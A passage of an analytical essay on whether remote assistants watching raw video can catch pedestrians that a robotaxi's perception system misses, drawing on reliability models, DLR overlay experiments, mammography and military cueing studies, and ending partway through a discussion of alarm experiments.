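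In that model, the same inputs are hard for both versions, so the pair can never do better than independent versions would. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the model to versions that teams produce by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance in the resulting formula, given above, can be positive or negative. A human eye and a neural network are very different methods, which is a reason for hope, but the covariance is still unknown. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the dependence between two versions has to be measured rather than assumed. They apply the same warning to systems with physically different instruments, which are less likely to break down together but whose designers may still have made the same mistakes. An operator watching the car's own cameras doesn't have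 even that physical separation, because the perception system uses the same cameras.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the reasoning to breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray for a human reader. The reader can examine the X-ray alone and then consult the marks, in which case the formula may apply much as it stands. Looking at both together is quicker, but the marks may influence where the reader looks. In the paper's invented figures for difficult cases, the reader wrongly clears 40% of patients with cancer if the software has marked the right features, and 90% if it hasn't.

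Looking at a raw feed beside an object view resembles the second way of working, so the *h* in the formula should be the person's miss rate when the screen also shows an object view without the pedestrian. That rate may differ from their miss rate with the video alone, because markings can make people less accurate as well as more accurate. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) presents a method for distinguishing the two effects, using data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer support.

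With the invented figures Strigini and colleagues use in the screening model, improving the software helps more on difficult cases than on easy ones. At baseline, 18.9% of cancers go unrecognised. Cutting the software's failures tenfold on easy cases lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cases without help. The same improvement on difficult cases, which are much rarer, lowers it to 17.1%. By the same reasoning, if a person is watching, a vehicle would benefit more from a sensor that works in the dark than from better detection in daylight, when the person would probably have seen the pedestrian anyway.

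### How often anyone is watching

Let *q* be the chance that someone is looking at the vehicle's raw feed when the system misses an object. If *q* is the same in every scene, the share of scenes with an omission that nobody catches is:

E[m] − q(E[m] − E[mh])

Using the dark and foggy example again, with 1,090 omissions per million scenes:

| q | Omissions the person catches | Omissions that remain |
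|---|---|---|
| 1 | 585 | 505 |
| 0.5 | 293 | 797 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 1,031 |
| 0.023 | 14 | 1,076 |

The last row uses Waymo's ratio of one assistant for every 43 vehicles. It gives a benefit of about 1%, which is a generous estimate because it assumes that each assistant spends every minute watching one car's video. Even assistants who never missed anything in the video they watched would catch only 25 of the 1,090 omissions, so a better display can add very little by itself at this level of staffing.

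Directing attention to the hard scenes would help more. If assistants spent the same total watching time only on those scenes, *q* would be about 0.23 there and they would catch around 116 omissions. Requests for help might have some of this effect, because they are more likely when the software has difficulty with a scene. But a request is less likely when the software misses an object and confidently reports an empty road, so *q* may be lower than average in those scenes.

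### The video shows only the present

Comparing the two views can reveal a mistake about what is on the street now, but it is much less help with a mistake about what will happen next. Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing appears in both the video and the object view, in the right place and with the right label, but the software wrongly predicts that they will wait. An operator comparing the views would see no difference. If the pedestrian walks out at 1.4 m/s, they reach the middle of a 3.5 m lane in 1.25 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 17 m.

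Some displays also draw the predicted path of each object. The operator can compare that path with what they expect, for example from a pedestrian who is looking at a phone, but the video can't confirm the operator's judgement until it is too late. The same limit applies when an assistant approves a route. The video can show that the route is clear at that moment, but not that it will still be clear when the vehicle gets there.

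### When the planner does not use the object view

The calculations above treat an omitted object as one the vehicle has no information about. That is reasonable if the planner works from the object list, but some newer systems work differently.

End-to-end models generally give an operator nothing to correct, but many still produce a list of objects. *GGDriver* (2026) describes UniAD, which links detection, tracking, prediction and planning in one network, and TransFuser, which has a detection branch as an additional output. It also describes "perception-free" planners, which learn without any object labels and so may have no object list to display.

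If detection is only a side output, it can be wrong while the plan is right, or the reverse. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) studies a design of this kind, in which the planner runs independently of the object detector. Object detection serves to train the part of the network they share, which produces a grid of 100 by 100 cells around the vehicle. The planner drove best when the researchers hid the outer 20% of cells on each side from it and merged the rest into a grid of 25 by 15 blocks, which raised its success rate in simulation from 36% to 57%. An object view drawn from the full grid could therefore show a car at the far left that is hidden from the planner.

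*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives a reason not to dismiss such object views. The object view and the plan are computed from the same internal layers, so when the view misses something, those layers may hold no information about it, and the planner would lack it too. A missing pedestrian is then a warning about the plan, though a less certain one than in a system that plans from the object list. Engineers may not keep the object view at all. In tests reported in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), training a planner without object detection and related tasks lowered its baseline driving score only from 83.6 to 82.6.

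Robotaxi companies use such designs to varying degrees. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture. Waymo takes a middle course. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo's perception software passes on both objects and "embeddings", strings of numbers that summarise the sensor data without naming what is there. A pedestrian missing from the objects might still affect the plan through the embeddings. But Waymo also uses the objects to check that plans are safe, so an omission could weaken that check. The post does not explain which of these outputs feeds the 3D picture that remote assistants see.

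A planner can also ignore an object that the perception system has detected correctly. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes a test by MIT and Motional researchers in which a car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The researchers had added a module that translates the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and makes the planner's decisions depend on them. The module showed that the planner was taking no account of the cyclist. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) explains that the vehicle had detected the cyclist correctly, but a backup system was doing the braking. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* adds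 that the planner's own path would have caused a collision.

This planner took detected objects as its input, so the problem isn't confined to end-to-end models. A raw feed and an object view would both have shown the cyclist, so an operator comparing them would have had no reason to worry. By contrast, in another test that Tomov describes, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, even after the researchers removed the cone, because the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

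Even a planner that uses the detected objects may weight them oddly. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed objects one at a time from the input of an end-to-end planner called SparseDrive and measured how far its plan moved. Removing objects that could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as removing irrelevant ones. In some frames, though, a single irrelevant object mattered as much as a real hazard. An ordinary object view would draw both as the same kind of box.

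Some newer driving models also write out their reasoning, which an interface could show beside the video. Whether this would help depends on the model. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the reasoning of several models with invented rationales, such as one for an emergency and one for a left turn, and the planned paths did not change to match. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites tests in which the written reasoning influenced the driving of one model, Alpamayo 1.5, but not that of another, ORION. With a model like ORION, an operator could read that the car has detected a pedestrian, confirm this on the video, and still not know whether the car will stop.

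## What have experiments with remote assistants found?

Only experiments can measure what share of the software's omissions a person would also miss. The closest ones for remote assistants are a series of studies at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that tested overlays of lidar points, boxes or colours. The overlays helped people a great deal in fog, helped when the video was poor, and made almost no difference when the view was clear. But the studies tested whether the perception system can help a person who cannot see well. The researchers do not report removing the overlay from a relevant road user to see whether anyone would notice.

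### Coloured lidar points over poor video

On a weak mobile connection, a vehicle may have to send its video at a much lower resolution. It could still send sensor data such as lidar points, which need less bandwidth. In *Assisting the Remote Assistant*, Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl (2024) tested whether the extra data make up for the lost detail. In an online study, they showed 117 people short clips of real city traffic at different resolutions, with and without lidar points on top. Software had first grouped the points into objects and coloured them by class, such as pedestrian or vehicle.

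Lidar points coloured this way are no longer a raw feed, because the colours show how the software interpreted them. A pedestrian the software missed could appear in the wrong colour or with no colour.

The researchers measured situation awareness objectively, scoring what people got right rather than how aware they felt. Resolution had a significant effect on this score. The effect of the overlay depended on the resolution, at least for perceiving what is there, the most basic part of situation awareness. According to a later summary by the DLR group, the overlay raised objective awareness when visibility was low. The published summaries give no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large the benefit was.

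This is the one DLR study in which omissions may have occurred by accident, because the software was working on real footage and probably did not colour every road user correctly. The published summaries compare resolutions and overlays, but not coloured and uncoloured road users. If the researchers still have the clips and the answers, they could take a first look at the question with little effort by checking whether participants were worse at noticing the road users that the software had left uncoloured.

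### Boxes around traffic in fog

The next DLR experiment used a harder task, in which a remote assistant decides when a vehicle can safely turn left across oncoming traffic. Schrank, Wilbrink, Brandenburg and Oehl ran it in 2025 with 3D boxes drawn over the video. To avoid clutter, they drew boxes only around road users relevant to the turn. The boxes reduced collisions, improved situation awareness and raised usability ratings, particularly in fog, while workload stayed moderate.

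In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with three camera positions. In their simulator, an automated shuttle bus has stopped at a city junction because it cannot receive the signal from the traffic light. The participant watches the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, waits for a long enough gap, and presses a button to make the bus turn. Gaps of three lengths repeat in a loop, with 5 to 12 vehicles in each lane between gaps. In the fog condition, visibility is 25 m.

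The 37 participants each completed 24 trials, two for every combination of camera, boxes and fog. The table shows averages across all three cameras. The fog figures come from the paper, and the clear-weather figures were calculated from its overall averages.

| Measure | Clear, no boxes | Clear, boxes | Fog, no boxes | Fog, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
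| Distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle | 27.2 m | 26.9 m | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−14 to 46) | 24.7 | 26.5 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Self-rated mental demand (1 to 21) | 10.7 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Self-rated usability (4 to 28) | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.7 | 17.5 |

The first two rows are objective and the other three come from questionnaires. (The paper defines the collision rate as the percentage of trials with a collision, but individual values go up to 1.5, so it probably counts collisions per trial.)

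Fog nearly quadrupled the collision rate without boxes but did not change it with them. In clear weather, the boxes had no measurable effect on either objective measure. For collisions, η², the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for, was 0.05 for boxes, 0.06 for fog and 0.07 for the interaction between them. Researchers usually call 0.06 a medium effect and 0.14 a large one. The effects on self-rated situation awareness were larger, at 0.17 for boxes and 0.21 for fog.

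Participants also took longer to start the turn with boxes, averaging 28.3 seconds compared with 23.5 seconds without them (η² = 0.02). Schrank and colleagues suggest that people waited until they were sure they had seen everyone, or that boxes and video compete for the same visual attention. The task may exaggerate the difference, because anyone who lets a gap go by has to wait for another stream of cars to pass.

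Camera position made little difference overall, but it mattered a lot in fog without boxes, where the collision rate was 0.36 from the driver's position, 0.23 from the camera labelled "bird's-eye" and 0.65 from the one labelled "third-person". With boxes, the rate was 0.12 from all three.

The labels of the two raised cameras may be swapped. The paper's list of camera settings puts the "third-person" camera 30 m above the street, pointing straight down, which would normally be called a bird's-eye view. The discussion also warns against the bird's-eye view because of its poor performance, although in the results the camera with that label performed best in fog. If the camera with the rate of 0.65 was the one 30 m up, it was higher above the road than anyone could see through the fog. People using it would have seen a grey screen when there were no boxes, and little except the boxes when there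 were.

In his doctoral thesis, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* (2026), Schrank draws together this line of work and concludes that the boxes can make up for bad weather when an operator needs to detect relevant road users. The collision figures support that conclusion well for people who see correct boxes in a simulator. Because hardly any professional remote operators are available for studies, the participants were ordinary drivers, mostly young and keen on technology.

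### Boxes, coloured figures, both or neither

Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked whether the style of the overlay matters. They made simulated videos of seven situations in which an automated vehicle comes to a safe stop, such as a construction site with pedestrians crossing in front. In four groups, 114 online participants saw the videos with boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, with the whole figure coloured in, with both, or with neither. Participants then filled in questionnaires but had no decision to make, so the study has no objective measure of performance.

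The style did not significantly affect how well people felt they understood and could predict the system (p = .408) or how much they trusted it (p = .748). Self-rated situation awareness did not differ significantly in any of the seven situations (p = .466 to .888). This fits the 2026 left-turn results, in which boxes barely changed self-rated awareness in clear weather. Brandt and colleagues suspect participants found the scenes too ordinary to need help with.

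The only significant result in Brandt's study was for complacency, the attitude that the automation needs little watching. The four groups differed overall (p = .042, ω² = 0.046, a small effect), but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 2.75 with boxes, 2.82 with no overlay, 3.03 with both and 3.14 with coloured figures. The paper's discussion describes complacency as lowest with coloured figures, but its table shows it was highest. The group sizes in the table also add up to 109, not 114. These results are too unreliable to justify choosing one style over another or concluding that overlays make operators complacent.

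The paper's argument about boxes is more useful for understanding omissions than its results are. When several pedestrians stand inside one box, an operator cannot tell whether the system has detected all of them or only one, so a missed pedestrian could be standing inside a box drawn for someone else. If the software coloured each detected figure instead, the missed pedestrian would be the only uncoloured person in the group.

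### Were all the real road users marked?

Brandt and colleagues say their participants saw a "perfect system". That may not be true of two of the seven scenes, in which cyclists are partly or completely hidden behind oncoming traffic, because the paper also suggests that the boxes did not mark hidden or partly visible objects. If a partly visible cyclist was unmarked, the questionnaires would not have recorded whether anyone noticed.

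The 2026 left-turn study describes no missing, misplaced or wrongly labelled boxes. In the 2025 version, the researchers deliberately left some real road users without boxes because they did not matter for the turn. These do not count as omissions, but they could make omissions harder to catch, since an operator used to seeing irrelevant people without boxes may assume that a person the system missed is also irrelevant.

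The improvement in fog is therefore evidence that a good perception system can compensate for a person's poor view, but not that a person can use the video to correct a poor perception system. In the conditions where the boxes helped most, an object the system had missed would also have been hardest to see in the video.

The left-turn task shows how dangerous a missed detection could be. Participants were looking for a gap in the traffic, and in fog with boxes, a gap was a stretch of road without boxes. If the system missed an oncoming car, the screen would show a gap where that car was. The car would become visible only 25 m away, a distance it covers in 2.25 seconds at 40 km/h, and by then the operator might already have pressed the button. Each participant could also have already done up to twelve trials with boxes, with no errors described, and learned that the boxes were the best guide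 to where the traffic was.

Questionnaires are particularly bad at detecting this problem. People who overlook an unmarked cyclist don't know they have done so, and may therefore rate their awareness as high. In fog, self-rated awareness rose from 10.6 to 23.9, and collisions also fell because the boxes were right. If a box were missing, the rating might rise just as much without a fall in collisions.

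The DLR collision rate largely counts mistakes that a real vehicle might have stopped. In the simulator, pressing the button started the turn, even into the path of a car that the automation had detected and marked with a box. All seven companies that answered Senator Markey say their vehicles can refuse such an instruction. The rate leaves out the collisions that would worry a robotaxi company, where neither the operator nor the vehicle has detected someone in the way.

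### Two studies that do include perception errors

Experiments that put errors into what a remote assistant sees appear to be scarce. Two recent studies of other people come fairly close.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested drivers of partially automated cars, who must supervise the system and step in when it goes wrong. In every automated trial, the car headed for a side collision with a motorcycle and gave no warning, as if its perception had failed. Another motorcycle passed without conflict, and the researchers varied the position of the dangerous one so that participants could not learn where to look.

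This is a good way to simulate an omission, but the drivers' task was easier than a remote assistant's in at least two ways. The drivers were supervising continuously, with the controls in front of them, whereas an assistant joins a scene partway through. The researchers had also told the drivers that the system was still in development, might falsely detect objects and could cause collisions, and it then failed in every automated trial. An assistant might work for weeks between dangerous omissions. Remote assistants would probably catch a smaller share of omissions than drivers do in this design.

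In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), crowdsourced participants watched real videos of automated driving, which the researchers classified by the kind of computer-vision error in them, including abnormal recognition of objects. Participants rated how likely and how dangerous an accident seemed in clips that stopped 0.4 seconds before a minor accident. Both ratings varied with the kind of error (p = 0.028 and p = 0.033). People may have noticed that something was wrong with the car's perception, but they were rating risk, not looking for errors, and the scenes that confuse computer vision may simply look more dangerous.

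### A direct test

The simplest direct test would add one trial to the end of the left-turn study, in clear weather, with the box missing from one oncoming cyclist. Half the participants would see the same scene with no boxes. This would show whether the problem is large, but not much more. If all 37 participants saw the scene with the one missing box and 11 of them cleared the turn anyway, the true miss rate could be from about 17% to 46%, and splitting the group in half would make the estimate less precise.

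A better experiment would use three groups of trained participants, who see the video alone, the video with an overlay, or the video and the object view side by side. It would not need a group that sees only the object view, because a pedestrian the system missed does not appear there.

1. The researchers build 64 short street scenes. In eight of them, the critical scenes, a pedestrian or cyclist is in the vehicle's path or about to enter it. In 24 others, a marked road user blocks the way, and in the remaining 32 the path is clear. "Wait" is then the right answer exactly half the time.
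2. A separate panel looks at the video of each critical scene with no time limit and is told where to look. The researchers replace any scene in which the panel cannot see the road user. This way, a miss in the experiment reflects a failure to notice and not a limit of the camera.
3. For the overlay and side-by-side groups, the researchers delete the critical road user from the object list in four of the eight scenes. Half of each group gets one set of four, and the other half gets the other set. Every critical road user therefore appears both with and without a mark, in otherwise identical scenes.
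4. Each scene opens with a request for help about something harmless, such as steam over a drain, well away from the critical road user. This imitates the way a real request draws attention to one part of the street.
5. The participant chooses "proceed" or "wait". After choosing "wait", they click on whatever stopped them. The click separates people who have noticed the pedestrian from people who are just being cautious.
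6. After all the omissions, two more scenes show a pedestrian labelled as a static object. These test misclassification, and they come last so that they do not put anyone on their guard.

The main result is how often participants choose "proceed" when the critical road user is unmarked, compared with the video-only group in the same scenes. The researchers should also report how often people wait unnecessarily, since someone who always waits will never miss a road user but is useless as a remote assistant. The instructions should tell participants that the system occasionally misses road users, because a company would presumably tell its staff this too.

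This experiment also needs an objective measure of situation awareness. At the symposium where Schrank gave the talk *Another Point of View*, Matthias Arend presented SAMBA, a new implicit measure for remote operation. Arend recommends combining it with SAGAT, an established method in which researchers pause the task and question people about the scene. In this experiment, researchers would have to save the questions for the end, because asking "where were the pedestrians?" after the first scene would make participants count pedestrians in later ones. Eye tracking, which Schrank and colleagues suggest for their follow-up work, could show whether participants ever looked at the pedestrians they missed.

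The number of participants depends on how big a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. For two miss rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of omission trials per group, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If people miss 20% of the critical road users on video alone and 35% when the overlay leaves them unmarked, detecting the difference would require 135 independent trials per group. Each person contributes four omission trials, but one person's answers tend to be similar. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group needs 54 people, or 162 across the three groups. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% would require about 436 people per group.

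Four omissions in 64 scenes is still far more than an operator would encounter at work, and people may become suspicious after the first. The researchers should therefore also report the miss rate for the first omission separately, although with 54 people per group it would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

Marked and unmarked scenes need separate scores, as the invented results below show. Suppose each of 10,000 scenes has one relevant road user, and the system misses that road user in 100 of the scenes.

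| Display | Person misses a marked road user | Person misses an unmarked road user | All misses by the person | Missed by both person and system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | No marks shown | 20% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Side by side | 12% | 24% | 1,212 | 24 |
| Overlay | 5% | 35% | 530 | 35 |

With the overlay, the person misses by far the fewest road users overall but the most of those the vehicle has also missed. Whether the overlay is safer than video alone therefore depends on how reliably the vehicle blocks bad advice about road users it has detected. In this example, if the vehicle never blocks such advice, the overlay leads to 530 dangerous decisions and video alone leads to 2,000. Video alone becomes safer only if the vehicle blocks more than about 99% of that advice.

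## Do people notice targets that the automation has left unmarked?

Researchers in other fields have done something close to removing the box from a relevant road user, which the DLR researchers do not report doing. In these studies, radiologists read X-rays on which software has marked suspicious spots, soldiers search terrain with the help of computer cues, and pilots fly with a computer-drawn landscape in the cockpit. All of them can see the full scene, but the markings sometimes leave out the thing that matters most. None of this evidence comes from remote assistance, and much of it involves still images, so it can suggest but not measure how large the problem might be for someone watching a street.

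A low detection rate for unmarked targets proves little by itself, because the targets may be hard for both people and the machine to see. The rate is useful when compared with that of people who look for the same targets with no markings at all.

### Cancers without a prompt

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) measured what mammogram readers do when screening software fails to mark a cancer. In an earlier British trial, the software's marks, called prompts, made no significant difference to readers' average performance. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in that trial, too few to study closely.

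The researchers therefore chose 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had placed no prompts on nine of those 20 cases, and prompts only in the wrong area on the other 11. Twenty practising readers, who all knew the software from the earlier trial, decided whether to recall each patient for further tests. Nobody warned them that the software would do much worse than before. They recalled so few of the missed cancers that the researchers then gave the same films, without prompts, to 19 other readers.

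| What the software had marked | Cancers recalled, readers with prompts | Cancers recalled, readers without | Healthy patients recalled, readers with prompts | Healthy patients recalled, readers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% | – | – |
| Only other areas (11 cancers, 12 healthy) | 53% | 66% | 8% | 13% |
| Nothing (9 cancers, 18 healthy) | 21% | 46% | 6% | 12% |

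Readers with prompts recalled about 39% of the 20 cancers that the software missed, and readers without prompts recalled about 57%. Seven of the nine unmarked cancers were each missed by at least 18 of the 20 readers with prompts, and two of those seven were missed by all 20. Among the 19 readers without prompts, six recalled one of those two patients and four recalled the other.

Some of the cancers may have been invisible. Six senior readers looked at the films again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable. Leaving those out raises the recall rate for unmarked cancers to 33% with prompts and 54% without. The difference shrinks only from 25 to 21 percentage points, so invisible cancers do not explain the gap.

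A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers without prompts also did nine points better on the cancers that the software had marked correctly, although that difference was not significant. If they did better because they were more skilled, the prompts may have lowered performance on the unmarked cancers by closer to 16 points than 25. The true effect could be smaller still, because correct prompts should have helped the first group on the marked cancers and so hidden part of the difference in skill.

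The readers without prompts also provide evidence on whether people and software have trouble with the same cases, which the formula for joint misses left open. These readers missed 10% of the cancers that the software had found and 43% of those it had missed. The researchers had chosen the cases by the software's errors, not by how hard people found them, so at least for these X-rays, what is hard for the software overlaps a great deal with what is hard for people.

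The arrangement was close to a side-by-side display. Readers had the films on a viewer and the prompts on a separate paper printout, with instructions to study the films in the usual way before looking at the printout. They may not always have followed that order, but having the unmarked films and an instruction to look at them first did not prevent the loss.

Few readers seem to have noticed that anything was wrong. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting, although there were also fewer correct prompts.

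### Did the readers overlook the cancers or dismiss them?

A reader can fail to recall a patient because they never noticed the tumour, or because they noticed it and decided that it was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that both happened. The decisions about healthy patients give some help in separating these explanations, because a reader who has merely become more reluctant to recall anyone will also recall fewer healthy patients by mistake. The standard measure of how well someone tells targets from non-targets, whatever their reluctance, is:

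d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of cancers recalled, F is the share of healthy patients recalled, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means performance was no better than guessing.

For films the software left unmarked, the table gives a d′ of about 1.07 for readers without prompts and 0.75 for readers with them. Readers using the software therefore became more reluctant to recall and also discriminated less well. If only their reluctance had changed, they would have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers. Reluctance would account for about 14 of the 25 percentage points lost, and poorer discrimination for the other 11.

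Where the software had marked only the wrong areas, d′ was nearly the same in both groups, at 1.54 and 1.48, so reluctance could explain almost the whole loss. Misplaced prompts apparently did less harm than a blank printout. (These values pool all readers and cases, so they are approximate.)

This calculation can't prove that readers saw the tumours and dismissed them. Readers who search less of a film will find fewer cancers and fewer harmless shadows, and reluctance to report what they saw would produce the same figures.

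Radar analysts show a similar shift. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) had 12 experts examine radar images with the help of automatic target recognition. With a more reliable system, the experts found more of the real targets but also reported more false ones. With an unreliable system, they reported fewer of both. The system seemed to change how readily they reported targets, not how well they could tell a target from the background.

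### Unmarked targets next to marked ones

A pedestrian whom the automation misses on a street usually stands among other people and cars that have boxes. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested a similar situation. They seated 16 people, half of them Army personnel, in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain, and asked them to search for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on a simulated helmet display pointed towards every tank and half the mines, and turned into a frame when the target came into view, but the soldiers had no cue.

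In one trial in ten, a nuclear device also lay within 15° of a tank or a soldier. The device was never cued, but it stood out from the background more clearly than the other targets did, and participants knew that reporting it took priority. They found it in 72% of trials when it was beside an uncued soldier, but in only 53% when it was beside a cued tank (p = .002).

Part of that 19-point difference may have arisen because each trial ended as soon as the participant reported one target. Anyone who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it had no further chance to find the device. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what people can see, but it is fairly realistic for remote assistance, where answering the vehicle's query can also end the session.

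The experiment also had no group that worked without cues. Participants in the soldier trials knew that cues existed and might have inferred something from the lack of one. Tanks and soldiers also look different. The 72% therefore does not measure how well people would have found the device with no markings at all.

Yeh and colleagues also compared symbols anchored to the terrain, as in an overlay, with symbols at a fixed place on the display. Participants found the device more often with anchored symbols, but the difference was significant only in the trials with an uncued soldier (p = .05). The display showed no cue in those trials, so the result is weak evidence that anchoring a cue to its target makes the cue less distracting.

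Yeh and Wickens then varied the accuracy of the cues in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel flew an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues again helped people find the targets they expected and drew attention away from the ones they didn't, but both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), describes the same pattern and probably draws on the same experiments.

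For a robotaxi company, this means that improving the perception system may make operators worse at noticing its remaining omissions, though the combined result can still improve. Suppose better software cuts the system's omissions from 100 to 10 per million scenes, while the share of those omissions that the operator also misses rises from 20% to 50%. The number missed by both falls from 20 to 5 per million scenes, so the street is safer even though the operator is less useful as a check.

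In the 2001 experiment, more realistic images also increased people's reliance on the cues when the cues were reliable. A lifelike object view with detailed 3D cars and pedestrians might likewise encourage more trust than a plain one, though the experimenters varied the realism of the terrain, not the symbols.

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson had 28 soldiers search an immersive virtual scene for people, with and without markings, and decide whether each person was friendly or hostile. The markings improved detection, especially at night, much as the DLR boxes helped most in fog. But this is an overall improvement, so a large gain on the marked people could hide a loss on the unmarked ones, as in the invented table at the end of the previous section.

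The detection system in that study was sometimes better at picking out hostile people and sometimes better with friendly ones. The soldiers adjusted their judgements of the marked people for this bias, but not enough. Operators who learn that a detector often misses children might also adjust too little.

### Pilots and the highway in the sky

A synthetic terrain display draws the landscape from stored map data, so it can omit an unmapped tower or another aircraft that the pilot could see through the window. This makes the display quite a good stand-in for an object view. Some versions add a "highway in the sky", a drawn path that the pilot follows.

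*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as an aircraft on the runway or a radio tower near the flight path. Pilots missed truly surprising events outside the cockpit 55% of the time with the highway display and 33% of the time without it. The comparison usefully includes flights without the display, but the studies did not all use the same events or pilots, so some of the 22-point difference could come from harder events in the studies with the highway display.

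Head-up displays, which project symbols onto the pilot's view through the windscreen, resemble an overlay. Pilots who used one missed 36% of all outside events, and pilots without one missed 27%. This suggests that overlaying symbols on the scene does not solve the problem of missed events, even though the pilot no longer has to look down. Pilots with the display missed fewer of the most surprising events, wherever they occurred (37%, compared with 48% without it), but the difference was not significant. Some of the pilots without a head-up display were flying with the highway display, which would have raised their miss rate.

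Pilots' expectations also made a large difference. They missed 50% of outside events that were the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already encountered one. Highway displays were more common in the studies of first surprises, so expectation probably does not explain the whole gap. Even so, showing operators a few real omissions during training seems an easy way to make them look harder.

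### Why a missing mark misleads people

Markings attract the eye, which leaves less time for looking at everything else. Wickens and colleagues built this idea into a computer model of a pilot's gaze. The simulated eye moves about twice a second. It favours places that stand out, change often or matter for the task, and tends to avoid places that take effort to reach. The model counts an event as missed if the eye does not land on it within 7.5 seconds.

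To imitate the highway display, the researchers made the instrument in front of the pilot more valuable and more changeable, and the window relatively less valuable. The model then predicted a rise in missed outside events almost exactly as large as the rise in the pooled studies, so where people look could explain the effect by itself. However, the researchers had chosen the 7.5-second limit because it fitted earlier data well. That limit would also be far too long for a moving car, which travels about 104 m in that time at 50 km/h.

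People may also stop searching too soon. A reader may decide that an X-ray with no prompts is normal before examining all of it. The evidence is mixed, because markings can make people search longer. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of radiologists looking for polyps in colon scans. Computer marks drew their eyes to polyps sooner, but the radiologists also spent more time interpreting the scans. The extra time helps them find unmarked polyps only if they spend some of it on unmarked parts of the scan.

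On a street, ending the search after finding one real hazard is harmless while that hazard remains, because the vehicle should wait however many others there are. It becomes dangerous once the hazard has gone. An operator who waits for the marked pedestrian at the crossing to reach the pavement might then let the vehicle proceed without checking beside the van.

Even an operator who looks straight at the unmarked pedestrian may take the missing mark as evidence that nobody is there. This reasoning is often sound. Suppose an operator sees a dark shape beside the van and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is a person. The system marks 95% of real people and wrongly marks 2% of harmless shapes as people. If it has not marked this one, the chance that it is a person is:

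(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 1.3%

The calculation goes wrong if the operator uses the system's average performance for a case in which it performs badly. If the system marks only 30% of people who are half hidden in the dark, the chance that the unmarked shape is a person is about 15%, rather than 1.3%. An operator would need to know how the detector performs in that kind of scene, not just its accuracy across all scenes. Even a 1.3% chance may be too high to justify driving at the shape.

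The mammogram readers had similarly learned from experience to trust a blank printout more than they should have in the new set. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had included only one or two cancers that the software left unmarked. In the new set, the software left 27 films unmarked, and nine of them showed cancer. Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on missing prompts can be rational, because this software put so many false prompts on healthy films that a missing prompt could be more informative than a prompt.

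### Alarms that people could check

Experiments on alarms show more clearly how access to raw data can help. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In a simulated chemical plant, an alarm system checked containers and showed a red light for those it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. It caught 80% of the faulty containers but also gave a red light to 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how common faulty containers were, so that the share of red lights that were correct ranged from 10% to 90% across five conditions.

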